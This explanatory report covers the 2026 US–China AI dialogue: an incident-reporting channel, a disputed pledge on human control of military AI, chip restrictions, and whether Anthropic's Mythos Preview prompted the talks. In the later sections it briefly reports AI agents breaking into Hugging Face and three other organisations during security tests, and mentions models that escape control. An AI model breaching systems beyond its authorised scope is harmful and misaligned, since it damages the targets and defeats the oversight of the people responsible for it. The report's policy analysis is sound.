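| 27 November | Date set for the next round of the dialogue |

The September discussion took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. The statements that followed Xi's visit to Washington, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

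*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. If they do, each may learn something about how carefully the other works that it could not learn from a product launch.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for the next round to settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it fails to. It mentioned models that escape or get out of control.

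An alert would be more convincing than most promises, because the government sending it would be admitting an embarrassing failure to its main rival. But an unused channel would prove very little, since one side might be hiding its accidents.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement. The Chinese account quoted by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is much less specific, with Xi telling Trump that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

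This does very little to bind either leader. There is no public text to hold him to, and a foreign observer could not tell whether an officer had weighed a decision or simply approved whatever the machine recommended.

The rivalry continued. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

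### Did Mythos Preview prompt the talks?

The timing gives the idea some support. American officials had shown little interest in such talks for over a year, then put AI on the summit agenda 17 days after Anthropic's announcement. The Treasury official spoke of coordinating against threats from non-state groups, the kind of danger a cheap and powerful hacking model would create.

Geopolitechs said only that Mythos "may" have been a reason, and it did not quote any official who said so. A summit was already approaching, and the two countries had argued over AI chips for years, so the topic might have come up anyway. The plans the Wall Street Journal described in early May covered unexpected behaviour by AI models, autonomous military systems and attacks with open-source tools. Only the last has much in common with what Anthropic had shown, but Mythos Preview was not open-source.

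Geopolitechs also compared Mythos to the Cuban Missile Crisis, which it credits with helping bring about nuclear treaties, and to the Chernobyl disaster, which led to rules on reporting nuclear accidents. A crisis and an accident are a closer match for what happened that summer. METR reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test in July. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests.

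These incidents came too late to explain the decision in April. They better explain the channel announced in September, although American officials had apparently been thinking about misbehaving models since May. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* links the September agreement to weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics.

Trade probably also gave both governments reasons to agree on something about AI, regardless of any particular model. Economic officials led the September talks, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the year's first two summits, alongside a $30 billion tariff reduction framework and an extended trade truce.

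Mythos Preview quite possibly made Washington more willing to talk in April, but there is much less evidence that it influenced Beijing. It does not seem to have made Chinese officials trust American intentions. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese observers feared that Congress or a later president would undo any agreement. Patell and Guest found this same doubt about changing governments hard to remove.
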